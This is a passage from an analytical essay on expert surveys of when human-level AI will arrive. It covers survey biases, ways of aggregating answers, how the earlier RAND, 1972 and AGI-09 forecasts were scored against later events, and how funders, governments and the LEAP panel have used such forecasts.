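The range is 1 − *r* wide, which is the fraction of people who didn't answer. Its width is 59 percentage points for the 2011 poll, 69 for the 2012–2013 survey, 79 for 2016, 85 for 2023 and about 90 for 2024. The number of respondents affects the width only through the response rate. By this measure, the 35 people who answered in 2011 tell us more about the roughly 85 people at their conference than the 2,778 who answered in 2023 tell us about the authors at six venues, though the views of 85 conference-goers are much less interesting.

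Nonresponse is a bigger problem for medians. If fewer than half of the people invited answer, the median for the whole population could be almost anything, because the others could all have said "2030" or all have said "never". Every survey in the table with a known response rate fell below 50%.

These are worst cases, and it is usually reasonable to assume something about the non-respondents. If between 30% and 70% of the 70 non-respondents would have said "before 2040", the range narrows to between 36% and 64%. But there is little evidence for any such assumption, since Müller and Bostrom's follow-up produced only three replies and the 2016 team's check covered careers rather than opinions. In their letter to the 100 most cited authors, 71 of whom didn't reply, Müller and Bostrom warned that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express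 their opinion".

No such formula exists for selection bias, because a survey contains no information about people who were never invited. Researchers have to compare groups, as AI Impacts did when it found that AGI researchers predicted earlier dates than other AI researchers. Reducing one bias can also make the other worse. In the 2012–2013 survey, the AGI group, which Müller and Bostrom considered biased towards early dates, had the highest response rate, 65%. People are more willing to answer organisers they know, and an organiser's acquaintances tend to share his interests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, still lists the possible over-representation of optimists as a limitation of expert surveys.

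### One date or three

Besides removing the ambiguity of a single date, percentile years reveal differences between forecasts with the same midpoint. Two surveys in AI Impacts' catalogue make a good example:

| Survey | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2039 | 2059 | 2119 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2288 |

If the organisers had published only the middle column, readers would have concluded that nothing had changed. Someone preparing for an early arrival would want to know about the ten-year difference in the 10% years. (The samples, the wording and the handling of the answers may all have contributed to it.)

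Three points still leave out a lot, and the curve that researchers fit to them can miss one of them badly. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data and found a respondent who gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Respondents never saw their curves, so they had no chance to object. Adamczewski also tried curves that match all three points exactly, and the group's result hardly changed. The poor fits therefore matter mainly for understanding what an individual thinks.

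The surveys also leave out small probabilities. Two people could both give 2035 as their 10% year even if one sees a 9% chance of arrival by 2030 and the other sees almost none. That difference matters if an early arrival would be dangerous.

The numbers also do not show what a forecast depends on. Suppose two people both wrote 2030, 2040 and 2075 on the form, but one thinks faster computers will be enough and the other thinks a new theory is needed. A long slump in chip production should push back the first person's dates and hardly affect the second's.

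### Average or median

Suppose three experts give human-level AI a 90%, 20% and 10% chance of arriving by 2040. The average is 40% and the median is 20%. If the first expert had said 30% instead, the average would have fallen to 20%, but the median would not have changed.

The average makes sense for someone who needs one probability to make a decision and has no idea which expert to trust. She might as well pick one at random, which makes her probability of human-level AI by 2040 (90% + 20% + 10%) / 3 = 40%. The average also keeps a minority's warning in the result. The median better describes the middle of the group, and it is safer when some answers may be careless, because one person who misreads the question can't move it far. Its weakness is that it gives little weight to how high the 90% answer is, even though that person may be the one who has understood the problem.

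RAND used medians, with quartiles to show the spread. For their population forecasts, Gordon and Helmer took the median of the panelists' figures for each year up to 2050. The AGI-09 survey and both Oxford surveys reported the median year respondents gave for each probability. Müller and Bostrom switched to averages for the long-run impact of HLMI, where every respondent had to divide 100% among five outcomes. That exception is sensible because the averages of such answers also add up to 100%, while the medians often don't. The 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys averaged respondents' probabilities for each year.

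The choice between average and median makes a large difference. In 2023, people who answered fixed-year questions about the automation of every occupation gave it an average chance of 12% within 20 years and a median chance of 2%. Within 50 years, the average was 25% and the median 10%. A fairly small group of confident respondents raised the averages. For distant years the effect reverses, because confirmed sceptics lower the average when most people are nearly certain. An averaged curve therefore tends to reach 10% earlier than a median curve and 90% later. This alone makes the 10% years in the Oxford surveys hard to compare with those from 2016 onwards.

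Averaging years instead of probabilities is much harder to defend. In 2023, the median respondent gave HLMI a 90% chance of arriving within 50 years, while the mean answer was about 457,000 years. The problem is milder in the 2012–2013 survey, but it is enough to change a conclusion:

| Group | Median 50% year | Mean 50% year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | 2040 | 2073 |
| TOP100 | 2050 | 2072 |

Compared with the most cited authors, the AGI enthusiasts gave a median date for HLMI that was ten years earlier but a mean date that was one year later.

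With medians, researchers don't have to choose between averaging years and averaging probabilities. If the median probability of human-level AI by 2040 is 50%, at least half the experts give it a 50% or greater chance by then, meaning that the year in which their probability reaches 50% is 2040 or earlier. Adamczewski preferred the median for this convenience, though he had very low confidence that it was better than the average.

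He also considered a third rule, the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. If two experts give an event a 1% and a 10% chance, the average is 5.5%. If the more sceptical expert says 0.1% instead, the average falls only to 5.05%, although her estimate is ten times lower. The geometric mean falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. But a single answer of exactly 0% makes the group's figure zero, and many respondents in 2023 answered 0% or 100%.

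### Whether the surveys confirm one another

In twelve surveys catalogued by AI Impacts, the median dates for a 50% chance of human-level AI fell between 2035 and 2074. The similarity of these results is less impressive because neither the survey teams nor the respondents were independent.

Bostrom worked on both Oxford surveys. Anders Sandberg, his co-author in 2011, helped word the 2012–2013 questionnaire. Stuart Armstrong, who had been analysing past predictions, made most of the graphs of its results. Müller had taken part in the AI@50 vote in 2006. Katja Grace and Allan Dafoe worked together on the 2016 survey with Baobao Zhang, who led the 2019 survey.

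The samples also overlapped. The 2011 respondents overlapped significantly with those from AGI-09, Müller and Bostrom counted some people in more than one of their four groups, and people from the 2016 survey were deliberately contacted again for the 2019 one.

Müller and Bostrom chose wording that would let readers compare their results with earlier ones. This is good practice for measuring change, but reusing a question also repeats its faults. The main surveys from 2009 to 2013 all gave respondents a probability and asked for the year. When the 2016 team tested this format against giving a year and asking for the probability, it produced earlier dates. Because the earlier surveys all used the same format, agreement among them could not have revealed this effect.

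Finally, respondents could read the results of earlier surveys. A magazine published the AGI-09 results in 2010, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* cited the 2012–2013 survey. A researcher who remembers seeing "2040" may give a similar date if she has little other evidence. Nobody knows how many respondents did this.

A simple model shows how much shared error could matter. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two surveys, so that ρ = 0 if their errors are unrelated and ρ = 1 if they always make the same mistake. Then *n* equally good surveys are worth

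*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With twelve surveys and a correlation of 0.5, the answer is 12 / 6.5, or fewer than two. The 0.5 is only an illustration, because a proper estimate would need many forecasts of events that have already happened. Gordon and Helmer saw the problem in 1964. They proposed a statistical model that would treat an expert panel as a measuring instrument, with a distribution of errors for each respondent and explicit assumptions about how independent the respondents were.

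The theorists from Thessaloniki and the 100 most cited authors had little in common professionally, yet their medians were close, at 2048 and 2050. This agreement is decent evidence that neither result was a quirk of one conference. It is much weaker evidence about when HLMI will arrive, because both groups were judging from largely the same public record of AI research and could easily be wrong together.

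The agreement is also a little suspicious. A machine that can chat for an hour should arrive well before one that can replace people in virtually all cognitive work. If surveys about such different machines give similar dates, some respondents may be ignoring the definition and answering a vaguer question about when "real" AI will come. The AGI-09 respondents gave different dates for different milestones, so they can't all have ignored the wording. But they saw the milestones side by side, and someone who sees only one definition has less reason to think about how demanding it is.

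### What each study learned from the last

Researchers adopted the use of percentile years from earlier studies. Baum and colleagues adapted their questionnaire from elicitations in other fields, mainly the 2006 elicitation on aerosols. The 2011 poll asked for the years by which human-level AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Müller and Bostrom kept those percentiles and the question about five possible outcomes, and added a question on how quickly superintelligence would follow. The 2016 team kept all of this, as well as the condition about science and the name HLMI, and the later surveys in the series did the same.

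Organisers also got better at choosing whom to ask. They surveyed the audience of one conference in 2009, four groups in 2012–2013, and every author at two conferences in 2016.

The discussion of earlier work in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* and the table of results in AI Impacts' catalogue both start with Michie's 1972 poll and omit RAND's study. In 1964, RAND had asked for the years by which an event would have a 50% and a 90% chance of happening, but this idea reached the AI surveys of 2009 through climate science. Other parts of RAND's method reached them only partly or not at all.

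The most obvious difference is that none of the later surveys in the table showed respondents the group's answers and let them revise their own. It isn't clear that the lack of feedback made the forecasts less accurate, since feedback hadn't improved accuracy by the second round of RAND's almanac experiment. The stronger argument for several rounds is that organisers can find out how respondents interpreted a question. Gordon and Helmer rewrote their question about machine intelligence twice because of how respondents had interpreted it.

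Müller and Bostrom's survey included a comment box, where a number of respondents pointed out how hard it was to write good questions. Far fewer mentioned the difficulty of predicting. The survey had only one round, so the organisers could publish the complaints but couldn't act on them. A similar problem arose in the later surveys, which found a puzzling gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations. According to the blog post *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, Grace originally meant "task" to be general enough to include a whole occupation. Many respondents evidently didn't read it that way, and after four surveys the reason is still unknown.

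The AGI-09 organisers collected and published some respondents' reasons for their dates. Unlike RAND, they didn't send one respondent's argument to the others and ask for new dates.

Müller and Bostrom also followed only in part Gordon and Helmer's proposal that respondents rate their own competence on each question. They asked instead for two general ratings on a scale from 0 to 9, which averaged 5.9 for the subject of the questionnaire and 6.3 for technical work in AI. They reported the dates by group and not by rating, so the paper doesn't show whether respondents who rated themselves most expert expected HLMI sooner.

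There are good practical reasons for leaving much of this out. RAND struggled to keep its panels together, and the contracts that Gordon and Helmer suggested as a remedy would be expensive for a survey of thousands. But not everyone has to take part in every round. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* proposed judging forecasts by how well they help people tell genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty, and confusion over a question is avoidable. The organisers of the 2023 survey could have asked a random hundred of their 2,778 respondents to explain their dates, shown them one another's reasons and then repeated the questions.

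## How the early forecasts have turned out

Comparing forecasts with what happened is a better test than checking whether surveys agree, since they can all be wrong together. This requires a well-defined event and a date that has passed. Most of the headline forecasts can't be scored yet, because the main surveys since 2009 gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by dates that range from 2040 to 2061. The forecasts that can be scored, at least roughly, concern a quiz show, RAND's list of inventions, a conversation test and some narrower tasks.

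### Scoring a probability

In January 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom also asked people at their Oxford conference how likely IBM's Watson computer was to beat the best human players at *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz full of puns. The median answer was 64.5%, and Watson won a month later.

The Brier score measures how far a probability *p* was from the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

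(*p* − *o*)².

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. The median forecast for Watson scores (0.645 − 1)² = 0.126, and would have scored 0.416 if Watson had lost. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whoever wins.

The score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but announces *p*, she should expect a score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* = *q*.

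One event is very little evidence of skill, however. Individual answers about Watson ranged from 30% to 90%, so scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.01. The philosophers' median of 50% scores 0.25, and the 70% median in the group from general academia and business scores 0.09. If Watson had lost, the philosophers would have scored better. One respondent mistook a training match for the real one, believed that Watson had already won, and may have earned an excellent score as a result.

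Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen, so measuring it takes many events. A well-calibrated forecaster's 65% forecasts come true about 65% of the time. Over 40 such forecasts about unrelated events, her success rate would usually be within 15 percentage points of that. Forty forecasts are therefore only just enough to distinguish her from someone whose 65% forecasts come true half the time.

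People quote the years by which experts in these surveys gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving, but these forecasts are especially hard to judge. A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so the score cannot distinguish good 50% forecasts from bad ones. Researchers would need such forecasts for many events to check whether about half had happened by the dates given.

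### RAND's automation forecasts

RAND's 1964 automation panel forecast enough developments for a rough check of this kind. The dates for two of the six developments below come from their rank in the panel's chart.

| Development | Median 50% year | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Computerised tracking of all aircraft | 1974 | Computers helped US controllers track flights by the mid-1970s, but a Malaysian airliner could still vanish in 2014 |
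| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | Crude systems were in use in the 1970s; fluent ones came in the 2010s |
| Widespread automatic decision-making in industrial and national planning | 1979 | Software makes many narrow business decisions, but governments don't leave national planning to it |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | Not by 1990 or 2000 |
| Automated highways and car autopilots | 1990–2010 | A driverless taxi service opened to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020, on ordinary roads |
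| A brain–computer link that extends intelligence | 2010 | Not yet; existing implants mainly restore lost abilities |

Only aircraft tracking arrived close to its forecast date, and only if "all aircraft" means those in well-equipped airspace. The forecast for automatic decision-making is too vague to score. The other four forecasts were too early, mostly by a decade or more.

RAND judged the forecasts more favorably in 2020, when it counted automated translators among the predictions that had come true. But it didn't check whether they had arrived when the panel expected. It is much easier to predict correctly that translation software will exist one day than that it will exist by the late 1970s. Half a century after the panel, machine learning researchers were still forecasting progress on two of its items. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, they expected machines to outperform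 people at translating languages by 2024 and at driving trucks by 2027. Outperforming people is harder than the panel's targets of correct grammar and a working autopilot, so the dates are only loosely comparable.

The forecast for the IQ-test machine is the clearest failure. Three-quarters of the panel's answers put the 50% year at 2000 or earlier, but no machine at that time could read and answer the range of questions on a standard test. At RAND's typical ratio between 50% and 90% years, the panel's 90% year would have been about 2011, which also passed without such a machine. Missing a 90% year is much stronger evidence against a forecast than missing a 50% year. The forecast for the brain–computer link has held up better, because at least a quarter of the panel gave a 50% year of 2600 or later.

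The panel's forecasts were not always too early. It expected centralised wiretapping to arrive last of its 25 developments, after one it expected in 2024. In 2013, the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed that American and British agencies were already collecting communications in bulk.

Two other RAND panels made forecasts that are easier to check. The population panel expected about 5.1 billion people in 2000, but there were about 6.1 billion. Gordon and Helmer had noted that the panel's figures were well below a simple extrapolation of past growth, so a forecast closer to the trend would have been more accurate. The war panel gave a 20% chance of another major war within 25 years. If "major" means a world war, that forecast scores 0.04. A forecast of 1% would have scored better, but we can't tell from one peaceful outcome whether the risk was 1% or 20%.

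### The 1972 poll

Of the 63 computer scientists who gave a date in the 1972 poll, 17 wrongly expected human-level machines within 20 years. Another 20 answered "50 years", which meant 2022. Hardly anyone would say that a machine had adult human intelligence by then, so this answer was also wrong if they meant "by 2022", but it could still prove close if they meant "around 2022".

The other 26 answered "more than 50 years", the most popular answer in the poll. They were right, since 2022 passed without such a machine. But the forecast was easy to get right, because it would hold even if such a machine were never built.

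In January 2015, Katja Grace of AI Impacts used the poll to question early AI researchers' reputation for absurd optimism. The poll's median wait was 50 years, longer than the 30 to 40 years in almost all later surveys. She also noted that the MIRI collection contained only 11 other predictions from before 1980. If those disagreed with the poll's 63 respondents, she argued, the 11 looked like the outliers. At the time, almost three-quarters of the respondents had not yet been proved wrong. If the 50-year answers are counted as wrong, that share is now 41%.

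Grace's argument is persuasive for researchers in 1972 but not for the field's first years, when, as she acknowledged, researchers may have been extremely optimistic. She also noted that the answer options were coarse, so someone who expected a wait of 35 years might have rounded it up to 50. Even so, a group that believed success was always 20 years away would not have chosen "more than 50 years" most often. The poll did not collect probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it.

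### The Turing test forecast of 2009

At AGI-09, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of a machine passing the Turing test by 2020 and a 50% chance by 2040. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, reported what they called the first evidence of a system passing a standard three-party version. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, 73% of the time. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1, given the same instructions, 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance.

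Two systems without the persona did much worse. GPT-4o won 21% of the time, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%. This fits a complaint by several AGI-09 respondents that a machine would have to fake human imperfections to pass.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a similar test in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to make imitation harder. In their final verdicts on 36 games, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The model met the passing criterion the researchers had registered in advance. But 36 games are too few to rule out that judges had a moderate ability to spot the machine. The shares of right and wrong verdicts differed by 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 33 points either way.

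In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) argue that claims of success are premature because none of the studies claiming a pass had followed Turing's original instructions precisely. When they ran his three-player game by those instructions, only one participant mistook the language model for a human. However, the paper's keywords include GPT-4, an older model than GPT-4.5. Its failure is compatible with a later model passing, particularly since GPT-4o also failed in Jones and Bergen's study.

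How AGI-09 scores depends most on how long the test conversation must last. Its organisers had recommended the one-hour version to people who asked, but Jones and Bergen's test lasted five minutes. If five minutes is enough, a machine passed in 2025, 15 years before the group's median 50% year. A straight line between the group's 10% and 50% points gives about a 20% chance by 2025, so the result was earlier than most respondents expected but well within what the group considered possible. If only an hour with determined judges counts, these results don't show whether the forecast was right.

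AGI-09's forecast for passing a third-grade exam is easier to judge. The median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of doing so by 2030. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), leading models now outperform PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They should easily pass a school exam for eight-year-olds, so this milestone almost certainly came early, though that doesn't establish whether they match a child's general problem-solving ability.

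### Forecasts of narrower tasks

AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) was an early attempt to score the survey's forecasts for narrow tasks. Levermore judged which tasks AI had achieved by early 2023 and gave the median forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. He also rescored the forecasts with the experts' expected times multiplied or divided by 1.5. Both scores were worse, at 0.26 and 0.29.

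Levermore concluded that the experts had done fairly well, and their forecasts do not seem to have been much too early or too late on average. But their score of 0.21 is only a little better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything, and Levermore admitted that his judgements were somewhat subjective. If he scored all 32 tasks, and the experts had given 30% to several that he judged AI had not achieved, reversing his verdict on one of those would raise the average by (0.49 − 0.09) / 32, or about 0.013. Four reversals would therefore erase the experts' advantage. Progress in language models also affected many of the tasks at once, so the tasks were not independent.

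It is too early to score most of the task forecasts from the later surveys. In 2023, for example, respondents gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to do each of two tasks by 2028: build a payment-processing website from scratch, and write a song that listeners couldn't tell from a popular musician's new work. Even if AI can do both by then, two successes would be weak evidence that the respondents' probabilities were well calibrated.

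More recent forecasts of test scores have been too low. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked its panel of experts how AI would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted that the best system would solve 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

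One reader replied that the leap was smaller than it looked. The test had only 15 problems, so the experts' forecast of 14% meant about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 got five. Earlier models had solved one problem each, but together they had solved three different ones. This is a fair point about how fast AI as a whole was improving, but the experts were forecasting the score of the best single system, and their forecast was clearly too low.

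The Forecasting Research Institute had found a similar miss in an earlier study, in which both subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) underestimated progress on three other AI tests. The same participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so general caution about technology doesn't explain their low AI forecasts.

RAND's panel mostly erred in the other direction. One possible reason is that the 1964 forecasts were about machines working in the world, while the recent ones were about test scores. A system can solve hard programming problems years before a company trusts it with a programmer's job. Sudden gains also make it hard to predict when a particular ability will arrive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models improved sharply at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. Neither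 track record helps much in predicting when human-level AI will arrive, and Levermore doubted that accuracy on near-term tasks predicts accuracy on distant ones.

### When a 10% year passes

Several of the years by which respondents gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving have now passed, including 2022 in Müller and Bostrom's combined results and 2025 in the 2016 survey. Even if no machine met the surveys' definitions by those years, that would not prove the forecasts wrong, because a 10% chance that something happens by a given year is also a 90% chance that it doesn't. But if the events a forecaster gave a 10% chance never happened on time, those forecasts would be badly calibrated.

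The date passing without human-level AI is still weak evidence about whom to trust. Suppose three people gave human-level AI a 10%, 80% and 0% chance of arriving by 2025. They therefore gave probabilities of 90%, 20% and 100% to its not arriving, which is what happened. The result favours the first person over the second by 4.5 to 1, but it favours the third over the first by only 1.1 to 1. When the years by which several surveys gave a 10% chance have passed, they don't count as several separate misses, because the surveys were all forecasting the same event.

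A forecaster should also update her later probabilities. If *F*(*t*) was her original probability of arrival by year *t*, and the event hasn't happened by her 10% year, her new probability is

[*F*(*t*) − 0.1] / 0.9.

The 2016 group gave a 50% chance that human-level AI would arrive by 2061. Learning only that it had not arrived in the first nine years would lower that chance to about 44%. But AI researchers also saw nine years of progress, and the surveys' 50% years moved earlier, as they should if that progress was faster than respondents had expected.

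Whether human-level AI has arrived by late 2026 depends heavily on the definition. No machine meets the definition in the AI Impacts surveys, which covers every task, including physical ones. It is more debatable whether any machine meets Müller and Bostrom's standard of "most human professions" or the 2011 poll's "virtually all cognitive tasks".

People who think machines have already reached human level can point out that models now pass for human in short conversations and beat specialists on difficult exams. The surveys' definitions required a machine only to perform as well as people, not to think as they do. Sceptics reply that a job, unlike an exam or a five-minute chat, can involve months of work, unexpected problems and responsibility for the result. According to the safety report, models may reach research-level performance across scientific fields in the next few years, though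 experts disagree about the timing. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* still treated AGI as a future event.

The sceptics, who doubt that human-level AI has arrived, have the better case under the surveys' own definitions, which require much more than passing tests. On their view, Müller and Bostrom's combined forecast of a 50% chance by 2040 cannot be judged yet. If they are wrong, human-level AI arrived at least 14 years before 2040, at a point by which the respondents had given it a chance between 10% and 50%.

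## How timeline surveys came into regular use

Authors, funders and governments cited the surveys long before anyone could check the forecasts. Most used the results as rough evidence of what experts thought and how much they disagreed, and few treated a survey's median as a date to plan around.

### The "weak conclusion" in *Superintelligence*

Müller and Bostrom had told the people they invited that the results would go into Bostrom's next book. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014) covers them in a few pages at the end of its first chapter and gives the dates from all four groups. Bostrom then warns that small samples, selection biases and, above all, the unreliability of subjective opinions rule out any strong conclusion.

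He thought the surveys did "hint at a weak conclusion", that it might be reasonable to believe human-level machines had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century and some chance of arriving much sooner or much later. At the very least, he thought the topic deserved a closer look.

The combined medians of Bostrom's respondents left a 10% chance that HLMI would not exist by 2075, but Bostrom thought 10% was too low even for 2100. He pointed out that AI researchers had more often underestimated than overestimated how hard it is to make a system work reliably in the real world.

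Etzioni's complaint that Bostrom relied on opinion surveys for his dates was fair, because the chapter offers little else on timing besides some published interviews. But the book's case for concern doesn't depend on a date. Bostrom argued that machines able to design better machines would deserve serious study even if they were fairly unlikely to arrive.

### What funders took from the surveys

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published a study of timelines by Muehlhauser (2015) while it was investigating the risks of advanced AI. He set aside most of the existing surveys because their respondents were mostly not AI scientists, were mostly enthusiasts for human-level AI, or had not been chosen by an objective standard. Only Müller and Bostrom's group of the 100 most cited authors had none of these problems. The median year in which that group gave human-level AI a 50% chance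 of having arrived was 2050, but the standard deviation was 110 years.

Muehlhauser wrote that we know "very little" about when HLMI will arrive. He thought the surveys weakly suggested that it would come this century, and his own 70% range ran from 10 to 120 years. He still found the surveys informative, because experts could have agreed that HLMI was at least a century away, and they didn't.

He also suspected that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years. Anything sooner seems implausible without a clear path to the technology, and anything later seems overconfident. If he was right, a median of 30 or 40 years might show only that respondents didn't know.

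Muehlhauser still wanted better surveys. He proposed repeating Müller and Bostrom's questions every three to five years, perhaps with the 300 most cited authors, and trying harder to get replies. He also proposed a Delphi study that would bring together people who had long studied the question and AI scientists who had given very different dates.

By 2021, Open Philanthropy's staff were using a survey more directly as a forecast. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead the organisation, summarised his views in *Where AI forecasting stands today*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He estimated a more than 10% chance of "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. His summary table listed the results of several technical reports alongside an expert survey, which he took to imply about 20%,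 50% and 70% for the same years.

His figures are close to the survey's, but he based them mainly on the technical reports, so the match doesn't show that he took them from the survey. He also discussed in the post why experts had not reached a robust consensus.

Beliefs about when human-level AI will arrive can affect funding. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* argued that Open Philanthropy had held bad timelines and that these had controlled its funding. It presented this accusation as a claim for readers to check, not as a finding.

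### Governments and the public

In October 2016, the White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The council described asking experts for their judgements over time as a potentially useful line of research, and cited Müller and Bostrom's survey as an example. It noted that half the respondents thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040, but called such predictions highly uncertain. In a footnote, it cited a review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips.

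The council didn't take its view of timing from the survey. The letter introducing the document called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's broad intelligence within 20 years, or by 2036. A straight line between the survey's combined 10% and 50% years gives about a 41% chance by 2036, and the same calculation for the most cited authors gives about 28%. Both figures are too high to call "very unlikely", though the council had a more demanding definition in mind, covering the full range of cognitive tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

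The National Science and Technology Council concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, because the right policies would be almost the same whether or not the worries were justified. But it recommended that a government committee track progress towards a list of AI milestones and update the list as expert consensus changed. It also warned that progress would be harder to track if competition made companies more secretive.

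Researchers studying public opinion also used the expert surveys for comparison. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports a survey in which the median American gave such machines a 54% chance of arriving by 2028 and a 70% chance by 2038. GovAI's researchers noted that the experts in Müller and Bostrom's survey and the 2016 survey of machine learning authors expected a considerably longer wait. The public answered fixed-year questions, which had produced later dates among AI researchers, so the question format probably doesn't explain the public's earlier forecasts.

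Governments also commissioned the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, under a mandate from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. In the foreword, its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote that his team had used new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to present more specific scenarios and forecasts, to help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes. The report makes no policy recommendations.

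Reviewers of forecasting methods also treat surveys mainly as a record of opinion. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, surveys show how beliefs in the field are distributed and how they change. The reviewers left open whether the move from 2061 in the 2016 AI Impacts survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey reflected real progress or the old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The habit can't be the whole explanation, since the 2023 date was 24 years away but the 2016 date was 45 years away.

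### A panel that answers again

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to survey the same people every month for three years. Open Philanthropy, which had called for repeated surveys in its own study ten years earlier, helped fund it.

The panel includes AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. At launch, 68 members were economists and 119 worked on AI policy. The institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters, who built their records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and to about 1,400 members of the public.

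In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040. The question uses a scale on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

Other questions resolve quickly, so they give a survey's organisers feedback sooner than questions about human-level AI can. METR, a research organisation, measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, based on how long a human expert would take. In April, the best system could do tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, the superforecasters' 3.5 and the public's 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a system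 that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. With more than seven months of the year left, all three forecasts looked likely to be too low.

LEAP also asks for probabilities and reasons. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported that experts' own uncertainty and their disagreement with one another each made up about half of the total variation in their forecasts. The 1972 poll couldn't separate these two sources of variation. For example, suppose one expert's forecast centres on 2040 and another's on 2060, each with a standard deviation of ten years. The variance within each forecast and the variance between their centres are then both 100.

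Murphy and colleagues also analysed 1.7 million words of participants' explanations. But people may not base their dates on such reasons. Muehlhauser recalled that when he changed someone's mind about one part of their reasoning, the date they predicted rarely changed.

### What LEAP's 2050 means

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Muehlhauser had asked for definitions that, like this one, specify the share of occupations, the level of skill and the cost.

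Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. Assuming this would happen, they then estimated the year. The median was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The date of 2050 is therefore not a 50% year like those in the earlier surveys. The experts' medians also included a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, on the same assumption. For someone who gave all the median answers, the overall probabilities would be:

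| By the end of | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 25% = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 50% = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 75% = 60% |

Her overall 50% year would fall between 2050 and 2065. That is later than the AI Impacts survey's latest date for machines doing every task (2042) and earlier than its date for every occupation (2098). However, the people, definitions and conditions all differ.

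Asking when the panel will agree that AGI has arrived makes the panel the judge. It also means that respondents are forecasting when experts will recognize AGI, which could be years after it is built if the experts disagree.

An earlier LEAP question shows how easily readers can misunderstand this kind of wording. The institute asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress as best describing events. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025) pointed out that the question literally asked for a share of panelists, not a probability. Someone who answers 30% for "rapid" may see a 30% chance of progress that everyone would call rapid, or may be certain of borderline progress that 30% of the panel would call rapid.

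The critic also thought that even the "slow" scenario described something close to AGI, which left sceptics with no scenario that matched their view. After readers objected to how the Forecasting Research Institute had presented the results, it revised its report and the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, later made a similar complaint about a different set of results. It objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's summary had lost the nuance of the full report.

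### Platforms and models

Surveys and panels compete with mathematical models of AI progress and with forecasting websites such as Metaculus, where people can revise their predictions at any time.

| Method | What goes in | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| One-off survey | The judgement of a chosen group at one time | Little, until someone repeats it |
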